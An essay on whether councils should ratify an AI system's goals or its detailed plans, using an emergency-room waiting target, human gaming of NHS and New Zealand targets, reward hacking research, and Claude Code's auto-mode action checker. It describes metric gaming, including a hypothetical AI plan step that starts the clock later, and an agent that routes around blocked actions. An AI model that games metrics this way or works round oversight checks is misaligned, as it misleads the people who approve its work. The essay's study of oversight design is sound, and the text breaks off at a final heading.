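# Ratifying plans instead of goals for AI systems that serve a public

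## Approving a goal and approving a plan

When an AI system acts on behalf of a public, such as a city or a state, some person or body has to authorise what it does. They can approve only the goal and let the system choose how to reach it, or they can also keep approval of the plan for themselves. The difference is small when the system can do little by itself, but it grows as the system gets better at making its own plans, because the people who wanted the goal would have refused some of those plans. To *ratify* something is to approve it formally, with authority, before it takes effect. People who study AI oversight disagree about whether a public should ratify the goals of such systems or their plans.

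Suppose a city council asks an AI system to shorten emergency-room waits, and the system can read hospital records, draw up staff rosters, rewrite procedures and send instructions. If the council approves only the goal, it passes a one-line motion that patients will spend an average of three hours in the emergency room by next December, down from four. If it also wants a say over the means, it votes on a plan of several pages. One entry might propose a lounge where patients who are ready to go home can wait for their medicines. The entry would list the nurses the lounge needs, the beds it should free by midday, and the risk that a frail patient leaves before anyone has arranged care at home.

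A *goal* is the result that people ask a system to bring about, without saying how. A *plan* is a stated sequence of steps toward a goal, with the resources, expected effects and risks of each. A *step* is the smallest part of a plan that people judge as one unit. A *reviewer* is a person or body that approves or rejects a plan before anyone carries it out. Here the reviewer is the council, or a panel of doctors and officials that it appoints. *Plan approval* is the rule that the system may act only on a plan that reviewers have approved.

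How a plan is divided into steps matters a good deal. A step called "Reorganise arrivals" could include both a second desk for assessing patients and a change to when the hospital starts timing them. A council that votes on it as one step may not notice that it has approved both.

### Ways to reach three hours

England has tried something close to this with human managers. Its National Health Service (NHS) aims for 95% of patients in emergency departments, known in Britain as accident and emergency (A&E), to be admitted, transferred or discharged within four hours. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) puts the figure for 2025-26 at 74.9%, and the NHS last met the standard in 2013-14. Patients who spend 12 hours or more in the department are twice as likely to die within 30 days of leaving it as those who spend two, though this association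 does not show how many of the deaths the waiting caused.

Many of the honest ways to shorten the wait lie outside the emergency room. Patients queue there because the wards are full. The National Audit Office puts average bed occupancy at 92%, above the 85% that the Royal College of Emergency Medicine considers safe, and in April 2026 patients well enough to go home accounted for 14.7% of all days spent in hospital beds. A good plan for the council might therefore deal mostly with discharge, rehabilitation and a records system that shows every ward which beds are free. Hiring, the obvious step, has helped less than one would hope. The number of senior hospital doctors rose by 26% between March 2021 and March 2025 and the number of nurses by 23%, yet visits lasting more than four hours rose from five million in 2021-22 to seven million in 2025-26. A council that wrote the plan itself could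 easily pick the wrong steps, which is a decent reason to want the system to do the planning.

A hospital can also meet the target in ways that help no patient. The simplest is to start the clock later. If patients first see a nurse an hour after arriving, and the hospital times them from that meeting instead of from arrival, a four-hour wait is recorded as three hours. Bevan and Hood (2006) report in *What's measured is what matters* that some English hospitals kept patients in queues of ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. This may have made the ambulances late in reaching other seriously ill people, and Bevan and Hood point to one fatal case. NHS England's (2019) definitions limit the gain from this trick by starting the clock when the crew hands the patient over or 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives, whichever is earlier. An hour in the ambulance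 therefore takes only 15 minutes off the recorded wait.

A hospital can also stop the clock early. A staff member in Southampton told The Independent that the hospital had relabelled part of its emergency department as an area where the clock stops. Waiting times can also be misleading without anyone cheating. HSJ, a trade journal for the health service, reported that some hospitals' own data showed thousands of 12-hour waits. The national numbers, which were measured from a later point in the patient's journey, were hugely different.

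Diverting patients is harder to judge, because it is sometimes legitimate. Suppose that of every 100 patients in the city, 60 go to the main emergency room and spend five and a half hours there, while 40 go to a minor-injuries clinic and spend an hour and three quarters. The average is four hours. The system then runs a campaign that brings another 80 people with sprains and coughs to the clinic, people who would otherwise have asked a pharmacist or stayed at home. If the council's figure covers both places, as the NHS figure does, the average falls to three hours, although waits in the main emergency room are no shorter. But sending people with sprains to a clinic is good medicine when it keeps them out of the main emergency room. Whether the council would accept the campaign depends on who goes where, which a one-line goal doesn't specify.

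The same holds for cancelling planned operations to free staff and beds, which British doctors reported in surveys that Bevan and Hood cite. A council might tolerate this for a week in January but not for a year. A sensible council would write such conditions into the goal (count waiting time from arrival at the door, cancel no operations), but it can only include the ones it thinks of.

Approving a goal can still be reasonable. In 2002, 23% of English emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department. By the spring of 2004, under heavy pressure from the target, that share had fallen to 5.3%, and patients were more satisfied. But while the official share of patients seen within four hours was 96% for 2004/05, only 77% of patients in an independent survey reported being seen in that time. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how far gaming offset the improvement, because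 no one systematically audited the figures.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

People can approve an AI system's means either while it runs, by accepting a plan before it acts, or while developers train it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided very capable AI systems into several "castes", three of which help describe approval while a system runs. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* acts on an open-ended mandate, possibly in pursuit of very long-range objectives. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, suggests that the castes differ in how far the system follows its own preferences and in how much say people keep while it works.

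If the council approves only a goal, its system is a genie when the order is "bring waits down to three hours, then stop" and a sovereign when the order is "keep them at three hours from now on". The guide counts even an AI holding down an office job as a sovereign, so the term can apply to a hospital scheduler. Plan approval fits an oracle when the council asks how to reach three hours and hospital staff carry out the answer. If the system carries out the accepted plan itself, it is what Bostrom calls a genie with a preview, which describes the likely outcome of a command and asks for confirmation before it proceeds.

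Bostrom thought the castes could ultimately do the same things, since each could imitate the others, and he pointed out that a sovereign could also offer previews. Plan approval is therefore best understood as a rule about what a system may do, which a city could impose on any caste.

A genie can also ask its user questions before and during a task. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists this as one reason such a system might be easier to make safe, assuming the system can recognise ambiguities. The hospital system could ask the council whether people in a parked ambulance count as already waiting, but it will ask only if it recognises that the answer is unclear.

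Previews have a similar weakness, because a preview of anything large has to leave most of it out. *Superintelligence 15* points out that a system that is wrong about what people value, and doesn't know how it is wrong, cannot draw their attention to the details that would make them object. Bevan and Hood, citing a parliamentary inquiry, report that an English hospital's eye department met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years. A preview that listed new appointments, costs and staffing would have looked fine. Requiring a plan to state the risks of each step helps, but only with risks that somebody has foreseen.

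### Approval in training

Developers can build human approval into a system before any city uses it. The *overseer* is whoever supplies the judgments used to train a system. *Outcome-based training* rewards the system for the results of its actions. *Process-based supervision* rewards each step for how good it looks before its results are known. Ought, a research organisation that argues for the process-based approach, gives the example of an AI adviser on business decisions. Outcome-based training would tune the adviser toward trades, product launches and hires that look good in hindsight, judged by returns. Process-based supervision would train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them thoroughly.

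In outcome-based training, the hospital system could run emergency rooms for many simulated months and be rewarded whenever the recorded wait falls. Under process supervision, an overseer would score a proposed step, such as opening a discharge lounge or changing when the wait is measured from, before anyone knows how it affects the recorded wait.

An overseer who scores an AI system's steps during training approves means, but does not approve any particular plan. The overseer scores many practice steps, perhaps for hospitals that do not exist, and the scores change what the system tends to do. The system later produces a plan for the city that no overseer has seen or had the power to veto, and the council had no part in the scoring. The overseer need not be a person, since developers can train a second model to predict human judgments and do most of the scoring. Medical licensing is similar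 in that examiners approve many of a future surgeon's answers, but a patient still has to consent to the operation.

A council's vote on a plan has limits too, because it doesn't change the tendencies the system learned in training. A system that learned to lower recorded waits may keep drafting plans that change how waits are timed. A city could require approval of both the goal and the plan.

### Reward, horizon and reward hacking

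The case for approval in training rests on a few ideas from machine learning. A *policy* is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does next. A *reward* is a number that scores an action or its result. *Reinforcement learning* is a way of training in which the system tries things out and the training process adjusts the policy toward whatever brings more reward. Usually it counts later rewards as well as the immediate one, so the quantity it tries to raise at each step is

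$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the reward for the present step, $r_2$ the reward for the next, and $\gamma$ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The *optimization horizon* is how many future steps' rewards count when training adjusts the present step. With $\gamma = 0$ the horizon is a single step, and the training is *myopic*.

Suppose that opening a new unit beside the emergency room costs money and earns a reward of −1, and that the following step, which uses the unit, earns +10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the opening is worth −1 + 9 = 8, and training encourages it. With $\gamma = 0$ it is worth −1, and training discourages it, however useful the unit would have been. (MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, keeps the short horizon and adds the overseer's forecast of a step's later usefulness to the reward.)

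*Reward hacking* is getting high reward through behavior that the designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) separates two forms. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells a user what the user already believes and the user rates the answer highly. In the hospital, the equivalent is recording a patient as gone who is still on a trolley. Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps in combination to earn a high total reward. In the paper's coding example, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests are rewarded for being correct but not for how much they check, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the model to write correct tests that almost any program would pass.

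Hospitals in New Zealand had a similar problem with people rather than AI. From 2009 the government wanted 95% of emergency patients out of the department within six hours. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals and found that all of them sometimes recorded departures early or moved patients into short-stay units to avoid missing the target. By 2012, admitted patients' stays at every site clustered in the last 15 minutes before the limit. Gaming increased as hospitals added or enlarged short-stay units, and where it was most common, senior managers' strategies contributed more to it than front-line staff did. A short-stay unit has good clinical uses, and a reviewer who saw only the proposal to build one would probably approve it. The unit doesn't improve the figure until staff move patients into it just before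 the limit, but without it they may have nowhere to move them. Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to detect than single bad actions, partly because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

There are four main views on approving an AI system's plans. Some hold that a public should approve only the goal, since working out the means is the job it gave the system. Others want reviewers to approve each plan before the system carries it out. A third group would build approval into training, so that the system learns from steps that looked good to people in advance and never from results it could have rigged. A fourth group doubts that any such approval means much once plans exceed human understanding, because a reviewer who cannot follow a plan has not really judged it. Two of the questions that divide these views are largely empirical. One is how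 well reviewers catch bad plans, either alone or through *assisted review*, in which AI critics or debaters help people judge work they could not judge by themselves. The other is how much time approval takes and how large its *capability cost* is, meaning the useful performance lost by requiring approval of means. The remaining question is political, and better measurement will not settle it. It is whether the approval that counts as the public's should come from the council, the patients, the hospital staff, or an overseer whom nobody in the city has met.

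## The case for approving only the goal

Voters in a democracy seldom approve plans. They elect a party that promises shorter hospital waits, and ministers, officials and doctors then work out how to shorten them. A city that gives an AI system a goal and lets it choose the means could fairly claim to be doing the same. Since the 1990s, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano) has been working out when leaving the means to others counts as democratic.

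### Citizens choose the aims

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and "Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens", his chapter in *Deliberative Systems* (2012), Christiano argues that citizens are in charge of a society as long as they choose its basic aims, by which he means everything people value for its own sake and the trade-offs between those things. Parties put together packages of aims, voters choose among the packages, legislators bargain until they have a majority, and officials and experts find the means. For example, whether a higher minimum wage would raise unemployment is a question about means, while how much unemployment a country should accept for better pay is a question about aims.

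Part of his reason is time. Law and policy are full-time work, and citizens already have jobs. He also thinks expertise matters less in choosing aims, because people come to understand their values and interests in the course of ordinary life. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, adds that modern societies have no public standard for who is an expert on values, so any official inequality of power over aims would favour some people's interests over others'. A councillor needs no training in hospital management to judge whether shorter waits are worth more than a new library. The same councillor will probably be wrong about how many beds a discharge lounge frees. (The system may also do better work when nobody restricts its choice of means, but that is a separate argument about performance.)

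In Christiano's version, the public has to decide more than a one-line motion covers. The aims have to be definite enough to guide policy, and citizens have to decide the trade-offs when aims conflict. A target of "three hours" doesn't specify what the city would give up to reach it.

The arrangement also depends on officials and experts pursuing the aims faithfully, which Christiano admits is "a very big if". He relies on four mechanisms. One is solidarity, the trust between people who share a background or convictions. Another is overlapping understanding: an economist can explain a theory to a policy analyst, who knows enough economics to follow it and enough politics to explain it to a legislator. The other two are sanctions and competition between parties and interest groups. Not all of these would work with an AI system, which shares no background with the patients and which the council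 can switch off but can't shame or vote out. Overlapping understanding and competition look more promising, since ward managers can follow the parts of a plan that concern their wards and a city could pay for a rival system to look for faults.

Christiano originally thought it was enough for experts to be pursuing the citizens' aims, whether or not the citizens knew it. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable confidence that someone is pursuing their aims, and some way to respond when they lose that confidence. Citizens can have this confidence without becoming experts, because the same four mechanisms should alert them when, for example, a party relies on science that the scientific community considers seriously deficient. The English waiting-time target fell short of this standard because, without systematic audits, the public had little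 basis for confidence even where hospitals reported honestly.

### Futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson has designed a system of government in which voters ratify only goals. He calls it *futarchy*, and its slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy adds up both people's values and their information, and that it does the information part badly. He would not change how it adds up values. In *Futarchy*, Hanson (2000) blames much of the difference in wealth between nations on poor countries choosing "dumb policies" more often, and many of those countries are democracies.

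Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, perhaps gross domestic product plus other things people value, and manage its measurement. When someone proposes a policy, two betting markets open on the future value of that measure. Bets in one market count only if the government adopts the policy, and bets in the other count only if it does not. If the price in the adoption market is clearly higher, the policy becomes law, and the other market closes and returns everyone's money. Later the representatives publish the measured figure and the remaining bets pay out.

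The city could use the same method for waiting times, where lower is better. Suppose a contract pays $1 for every minute of the average wait next December. It trades at $205 in a market where trades count only if the city opens a discharge lounge, and at $220 in one where they count only if it does not. Traders therefore expect the lounge to cut the average wait by 15 minutes, and the city opens it. If the average turns out to be 195 minutes, everyone who sold at $205 makes $10 per contract. A nurse who knew in advance that the lounge would work better than others thought had a reason to sell, and her selling would have pushed the price down toward $195.

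Nobody in this process has to understand the lounge, explain why it works, or like it. An AI system could make the proposals, place the bets, or both. Hanson (2013) developed the idea in detail in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, considering thirty-three design issues before settling on a specific design.

Hanson's scheme still has weaknesses. The bets pay out on the recorded figure, so if the system proposed starting the clock later, the price would correctly fall. Hanson's safeguard is that elected representatives keep control of the measure, which works only if they notice that a proposal changes it. The price also may not reflect what a policy causes. If traders expect the lounge to open mainly in years when the hospital has money to spare, the price will include the effect of that money.

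A broader measure would prevent much of the gaming. The council could have traders bet on a score that combined waiting times with deaths, cancelled operations and cost. But it would have to state, before seeing any proposals, how many minutes of waiting one cancelled operation is worth.

### Legitimacy through results

Defenders of goal-only approval can also argue that good results justify the power that produced them. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished *input legitimacy*, which comes from the people choosing who governs, from *output legitimacy*, which comes from solving the people's problems. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the idea of output legitimacy developed around the European Union, whose voters have only indirect control over much of what it does. The EU's defenders could instead cite achievements such as the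 common market.

Engel and colleagues tested the two ideas in a laboratory. Participants earned money at a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax to one of ten listed organisations. By default a random draw picked the recipient, but participants could pay for a system that gave them some influence over the choice. The more influence a system gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Engel concludes that they wanted influence mainly as a way of getting the result they wanted, rather than for the sake of having a say, because most of them believed (correctly) that other people would also vote for recipients they themselves found acceptable.

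That gives the goal-only view some support, but less than it seems to. The participants were voting on where their money should go, which is closer to choosing an aim than a means. The experiment did not test whether people would let someone else pursue their chosen cause by any method that worked.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, reject the whole approach. They argue that writers on automated decisions keep confusing legitimacy, which concerns why anyone is entitled to hold power over others, with accuracy, expertise or efficiency. Their example is COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk before trial. It gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over detention that had belonged to the state. On their argument, better scores would not have entitled the company to that influence. They allow that people who use powers the law already gives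 them may need no new authorisation. A hospital manager probably needs none to have an AI system draft the rosters she used to write, but a system that decides which patients go home early has a new kind of power over them.

A defender of goal-only approval can reasonably answer that the council did vote. The system's authority comes from that vote as well as from its results, though whether a council's vote counts as the public's is a separate question. People can still dispute how much a vote on a goal can authorise.

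### Learning what the goal means

The philosopher Henry Richardson makes the main objection in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002). He argues that people work out what they want from a goal partly by choosing among means, because the options raise questions that the goal left open. If he is right, a goal fixed in advance leaves real political choices to whoever picks the means, even when that person is honest and competent.

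Suppose that of every 100 emergency patients, 75 have minor problems and spend three hours in the emergency room, while 25 are seriously ill and spend seven. The average is four hours. The system finds two plans that would each cut the average to three. The first opens a fast track for minor cases, who would spend an hour and 40 minutes there, while the seriously ill would still spend seven hours. The second frees beds by sending older patients home from the wards two days earlier, to be cared for by relatives. The seriously ill would then spend four hours in the emergency room, and everyone else two hours and 40 minutes.

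If the council has approved only the average wait as the goal, the system may choose either plan. Most councillors who saw the plans side by side would probably realise that they had been thinking of the seriously ill. They would also notice that the plan that helps the seriously ill requires sons and daughters to take days off work, which nobody mentioned when the council debated waiting times. How much unpaid care an hour's wait is worth is a question about values, and it came up only because somebody compared the plans.

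On Christiano's account, that trade-off belongs to the citizens, so a system that settles it alone oversteps. But the citizens would have had to settle it before seeing what it was. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, moves partway toward Richardson's position. He calls his own model of citizens as choosers of aims incomplete, and says that citizens may rethink their aims once they see that society has done what it can to achieve them and see what that society is like.

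But in Christiano's account people rethink their aims after seeing the results, whereas in Richardson's they do so while choosing the means. For waiting times, rethinking the goal afterwards may often be soon enough. The council can look at December's figures, see that the seriously ill have gained nothing, and write a better goal for next year. Rethinking afterwards is much too late if the system has already closed a ward and the staff have found other jobs. Richardson's objection also becomes somewhat weaker as a public gains experience with a goal. A council that has studied the English and New Zealand hospitals already knows many of the questions that "three hours" leaves open.

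### Adding limits to the goal

One reply to Richardson is that the council can write what it has learned into the goal. Christiano's definition already allows this, since basic aims can include constraints on what the state does as well as results it should bring about. For example, the council could add a rule that the seriously ill must gain at least as many minutes as everyone else, which would exclude the fast-track plan.

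Limits can restrict the size, duration or procedure of an action instead of banning it. American tariff law has examples of all three, which Chief Justice John Roberts listed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Where Congress has let the president set tariffs, it has capped some at 50% and others at 15% for no more than 150 days. It also requires an investigation, public hearings and a report before he can impose some of them. A council could likewise let the hospital system postpone up to 5% of planned operations, for no more than 30 days, once the medical director has reported on the reasons.

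Such limits work well against acts that somebody can name in advance and count afterwards. Most also add little work or delay, because the council writes them once and the system can then act without waiting for anyone. They work much less well against acts that nobody has named. If the council forbids the hospital to cancel planned operations, for example, the system can book fewer of them, which lengthens the list of patients without a date. The council can limit that list too, but only after it notices the problem.

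Limits on single steps also miss combinations of steps, such as New Zealand's short-stay units and the last-minute transfers into them. No limit would have covered the relatives' unpaid care, because the council had not realized that this work mattered to it.

A council could respond by adding more bans, but every ban rules out some good plans along with the bad ones. Under some limits, the council also approves more than the goal. For example, if the system may not close a ward until the council has held a hearing and agreed, the council is approving that part of the plan.

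### Extraordinary means

Legislatures have a similar problem when they give government agencies broad mandates. American courts address it with a default rule, the *major questions doctrine*, under which a broad mandate does not authorise extraordinary means unless Congress has clearly said so. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), which concerned a 2015 rule called the Clean Power Plan. The law required the agency to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the Court refused to read those words as a power to force the whole country away from coal.

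According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), the doctrine applies when the history and breadth of the power an agency claims, or its economic and political significance, are extraordinary. Courts should then hesitate to accept the claim, and the agency must point to "clear congressional authorization". The Court used similar reasoning to hold that a mandate to ensure safe workplaces did not cover a vaccine requirement for 84 million Americans, and that a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules did not cover cancelling $430 billion of debt.

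In the tariff case, Donald Trump had imposed tariffs on goods from almost every country under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports. In February 2026 the Court held, six to three, that the law did not authorise them. Only three of the six, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. They pointed out that a law can deal with a major problem without granting every major power that might help. The other three, led by Elena Kagan, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. All six agreed that a power to regulate something does not include a power to regulate it by taxing it. The three dissenters thought the law's wording clearly covered tariffs.

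Law professor Ronald Levin's essay *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) concludes that the doctrine may matter less than it once seemed to. Barrett now describes her version as ordinary statutory interpretation, and Levin finds no sign that Roberts would have decided differently without the doctrine. A weaker doctrine would matter more to American agencies than to a city, which could write such a rule into its own mandate whatever the courts do.

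Under such a rule, a vote for three-hour waits would not authorise the system to close the minor-injuries clinic or move all surgery to the next town. The system would need the council's explicit approval for either. The rule covers some means that nobody thought to ban, which a list of limits can't do. It would also delay good ideas that are large and new, though that delay seems acceptable.

The major questions doctrine does not cover small steps. Starting the clock later costs almost nothing, and no judge would call it a major question. Courts also tend to act late. By the time the government lost the tariff case, it had collected more than $200 billion, which it is now refunding to importers. A refund cannot undo the harm to a patient whom a hospital sent home too early. To protect patients, someone would have to recognise an extraordinary step before the system took it. The city could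 leave that judgment to the system, or it could have someone read the plan first.

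## The case for approving each plan before it is carried out

If a council reads the plan first, it can refuse a step and only a redraft is needed, whereas reversing the step afterwards may be expensive or impossible. This is the main argument for plan approval, and it is strongest for acts that nobody can undo and for side effects on people outside the emergency room, who are not counted in the recorded wait.

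Reading a plan also takes less foresight than writing limits, because councillors only have to recognise a problem when they see it. For example, if a plan had relatives care for 30 patients a week for two extra days, somebody would probably ask about it, even if nobody had thought to write a rule against it.

The other argument is that approving a plan gives more definite consent than approving a goal. A patient who agrees to have her gallbladder removed has agreed to something more specific than whatever will stop the pain, so if the surgeon removes something else, everyone can tell that he exceeded her consent. A council that approved only the goal of three-hour waits can't as easily tell whether the system exceeded its authority by sending older patients home early, because the council decided nothing about them. If it had approved a plan, it could check what the system did against that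 plan. Approving a plan also makes the councillors responsible for the steps in it, so they can't tell a patient's angry daughter that they only voted for shorter waits.

The case for approving each plan depends on whether reviewers notice what is wrong with it, which is an empirical question, and on whether the system then does what the plan describes.

### From the goal to the finished work

The procedure begins like goal-only approval, with the council setting the goal and whatever limits it can think of. Here the goal is an average wait of three hours by next December, counted from arrival at the door, and the limit is that the hospital may postpone no more than 5% of planned operations. Stating the limits early saves time because the system doesn't have to draft plans that the council would obviously refuse.

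The system then writes the plan. While planning, it should be able to read records but not change anything, or it could start acting before the plan is approved. The AI company Anthropic makes a similar distinction in Claude Code, its programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may read files and search code without asking, because those tools cannot alter anything.

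The plan should list its steps, resources and predicted effects, and mark every act that would be hard to undo. It should describe the alternatives the system rejected and why, since people often find out what they want by comparing options. It also needs stopping conditions, which are results that require the system to halt, such as a rise in the number of patients who return within a week of going home.

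Reviewers can accept the plan, amend it or reject it. Amending is difficult because the steps depend on one another. If the council strikes out a discharge lounge, a later step that relied on the lounge for free beds no longer works. The system therefore has to recalculate and resubmit the whole plan before the approval takes effect. Approval should also expire, since a plan based on March's bed numbers may be a bad one by October.

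Once work begins, somebody other than the system compares its actions with the plan the council approved. An auditor could do this using staff rosters, admission records and a log of the instructions the system sent. If a step would require something outside the plan, the system halts that step and returns to the reviewers, while unaffected steps continue. For example, if the hospital cannot recruit nurses for the lounge, the system may propose borrowing some from intensive care, but it must wait for the reviewers to agree.

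*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a small version of this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card. An agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out one action at a time in a simulation. The study varied how much users took part in each stage. Separating planning from execution was meant to make the task clearer, give users less to keep in mind at once, and help them understand the whole task before the first action. Users who took part could repair imperfect plans and fix errors in execution. But in some tasks their changes made the plan worse, and plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong.

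### A sample plan

Suppose the system submits the plan below, which is abridged. The average wait is now 240 minutes, and the predicted savings add up to the 60 minutes the council wants.

| Part of the plan | What the system proposes | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Open a discharge lounge with four nurses from other wards. Frees 12 beds by midday. Saves 20 minutes. | Which wards lose the nurses? Who checks that a frail patient has care at home before leaving? |
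| Step 2 | Prepare medicines the evening before patients go home. Needs one more pharmacist. Saves 5 minutes. | Nothing serious. |
| Step 3 | Replace the arrivals software with a version that records patients at their first assessment. Saves 15 minutes. | Why would new software shorten anyone's wait? Does the clock now start later? |
| Step 4 | Open a 12-bed short-stay unit beside the emergency room. Saves 10 minutes. | Which patients go there, and when? Does the clock stop when they do? |
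| Step 5 | Close a 16-bed rehabilitation ward and move its staff into home-care teams. Saves 10 minutes. Hard to undo. | Can the home-care teams start before the ward closes? What happens to patients who live alone? |
| Rejected alternatives | A fast track for minor cases, because the seriously ill would gain nothing. More emergency doctors, because the hospital is short of beds. | How much would each have saved? Did the system look for a plan that closes no ward? |
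| Stopping conditions | Halt if more than 8% of patients return within a week of going home, up from 6% now. | Who counts them? Why is there no condition for deaths? |

Step 3 looks like an ordinary software purchase, but it breaks one of the council's limits. If patients now wait about 15 minutes for their first assessment, the step's entire saving comes from starting the measurement later. Without it, the plan reaches only 195 minutes. The council can accept 195 or ask the system for another idea. If it had approved only the goal, it would have seen a figure of 180 in December and considered the plan a success.

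Step 5 is also a problem, because it closes 16 beds, more than the lounge frees by midday. The closure may still make sense if the home-care teams can look after enough patients, but the system has to show that they can. A reviewer who read each step separately could easily miss the conflict.

### Previewing the result

Bostrom's genie with a preview would give the council something shorter, perhaps that by December the average wait will be three hours, the programme will have cost $4 million and one ward will have closed. The council would learn about the ward closure but not about the software, because the preview would be the same whether patients waited less or the clock started later.

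Patients can judge a preview as well as doctors can, because it takes no knowledge of hospitals, but they have to trust the forecast. People who read a plan can check the steps against what they know, though they may struggle to predict the effects. A ward nurse might see that a lounge with four nurses can't free 12 beds by midday, but not know how the whole plan would affect the city's care homes. The predicted effects in a plan already serve as a partial preview, so reviewers can consider both the steps and the effects. If the system predicts an effect that no step explains, they should ask where it comes from.

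Confirming a preview also leaves the system free to change its methods. If it meets an obstacle, it can switch to other means and still deliver the result the council confirmed. If the council approved the steps, the system needs new approval before it can make the same switch. A preview is therefore enough only where the council doesn't mind how the system achieves the result.

### Whole plans, stages and single acts

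Reviewers can approve a whole plan at once, one stage at a time, or every single act. Reading the whole plan shows them how its steps combine. They can compare the 16 beds lost with the 12 freed, or notice that the new short-stay unit comes with a rule for moving patients just before a time limit, as in New Zealand. But the later parts of a long plan depend on guesses about what the earlier parts will achieve. A single vote also encourages packages, in which the council accepts new software it doesn't want in order to get the lounge.

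Approving a plan in stages lets reviewers learn from results. The council might approve the lounge and the medicines in January, look at the figures in April and only then decide about the ward. By then it would know whether the lounge frees 12 beds or five. But early stages create pressure to approve later ones. A council that has paid for a short-stay unit will find it awkward to refuse the transfers that make the unit look useful. It helps to read an outline of the whole plan at the start and to leave the irreversible steps until last.

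Approving single acts gives the most definite consent, since the reviewer sees exactly what is about to happen. But running a busy hospital involves thousands of small acts, most of which look harmless alone, and people who approve things all day stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to approve one action. This suggests that people treat a plan as a proposal to consider, while they treat a permission prompt as an interruption. It doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes in plans, because most single actions are probably routine and a plan contains more to disagree with.

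Reviewers should define an act by what it does, whatever the system calls it. Claude Code's automated checker treats a chain of linked commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker examines what the script will do. "Install the new arrivals software" likewise sounds like a single act, but it includes changing the clock.

A city could read the whole plan in outline, release it in stages and require separate approval for each irreversible act, rather than choose one unit of approval for everything. Anthropic gives similar advice for high-stakes changes to live systems. It tells users to review the agent's actions themselves in those cases, although it now recommends automated checks for most work.

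### Planning for what might go wrong

Hospitals seldom get through a winter as planned, because flu arrives early, nurses fall ill or a scanner breaks down. The system could cover all of this with one line in its plan, such as "adjust staffing and patient flow as needed". But that line would also permit it to remove every nurse from a ward, so the council would again be approving a goal instead of a plan.

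Alternatively, the system could write a response to every combination of events. If each of $n$ events may or may not happen, there are $2^n$ combinations, or 32 for five events and 1,024 for ten. At half a page per response, a plan covering ten events would fill 512 pages, which no councillor would read.

Most combinations of events do not need their own entry. A broken scanner and a late delivery of medicines call for separate responses, so one rule for each is enough, and ten unrelated events need only ten rules. Events that interact are harder to plan for. The hospital might keep the lounge open overnight if flu fills the wards, but close it to save staff if nurses fall ill. If both happen at once, the two rules conflict. The system can write out the few such combinations that seem likely and return to the reviewers if a different one occurs.

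It can also ask for limited discretion, for example to move up to four nurses a day between wards, but never out of intensive care. This is a small-scale version of approving a goal with limits, and it has the same weakness, which is that the limits can leave gaps. Moving four nurses a day from the same ward would soon leave it with none, so the council would also want a minimum for each ward. But the gaps are easier to find because the discretion covers only one kind of act. For emergencies that cannot wait for a meeting, the plan can name someone, such as the senior doctor on duty, who may approve a departure from it on the council's behalf.

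### How current agents ask for approval

Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work. It also used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file, but since 14 August 2026 new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions have defaulted to "auto mode". In this mode a second model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, so the change will reach people who never write code. Users can still approve the plan, but the second model now does most of the checking of individual actions.

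The checker works from the user's own words. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program, does not cover deleting the copies on a shared server. The checker never sees the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. It also examines each handover of work between agents, because the second agent would otherwise treat the first one's instructions as the user's. A hospital system that gave tasks to other programs would need the same protection.

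Anthropic has tested a checker that compares an agent's actions with the user's request, which is close to comparing them with a plan. In tests on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the checker missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the act as covered by something the user had said or approved earlier. A written plan should make that mistake less common, since the checker could look for the act in a list.

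When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task and carries on. Hospitals should not copy this, because under plan approval the other way is itself a departure from the plan and needs approval. Programmers can accept Claude's approach for much of their work because they can restore an earlier version of a file, but the city can't restore a ward that way.

### Keeping to the plan

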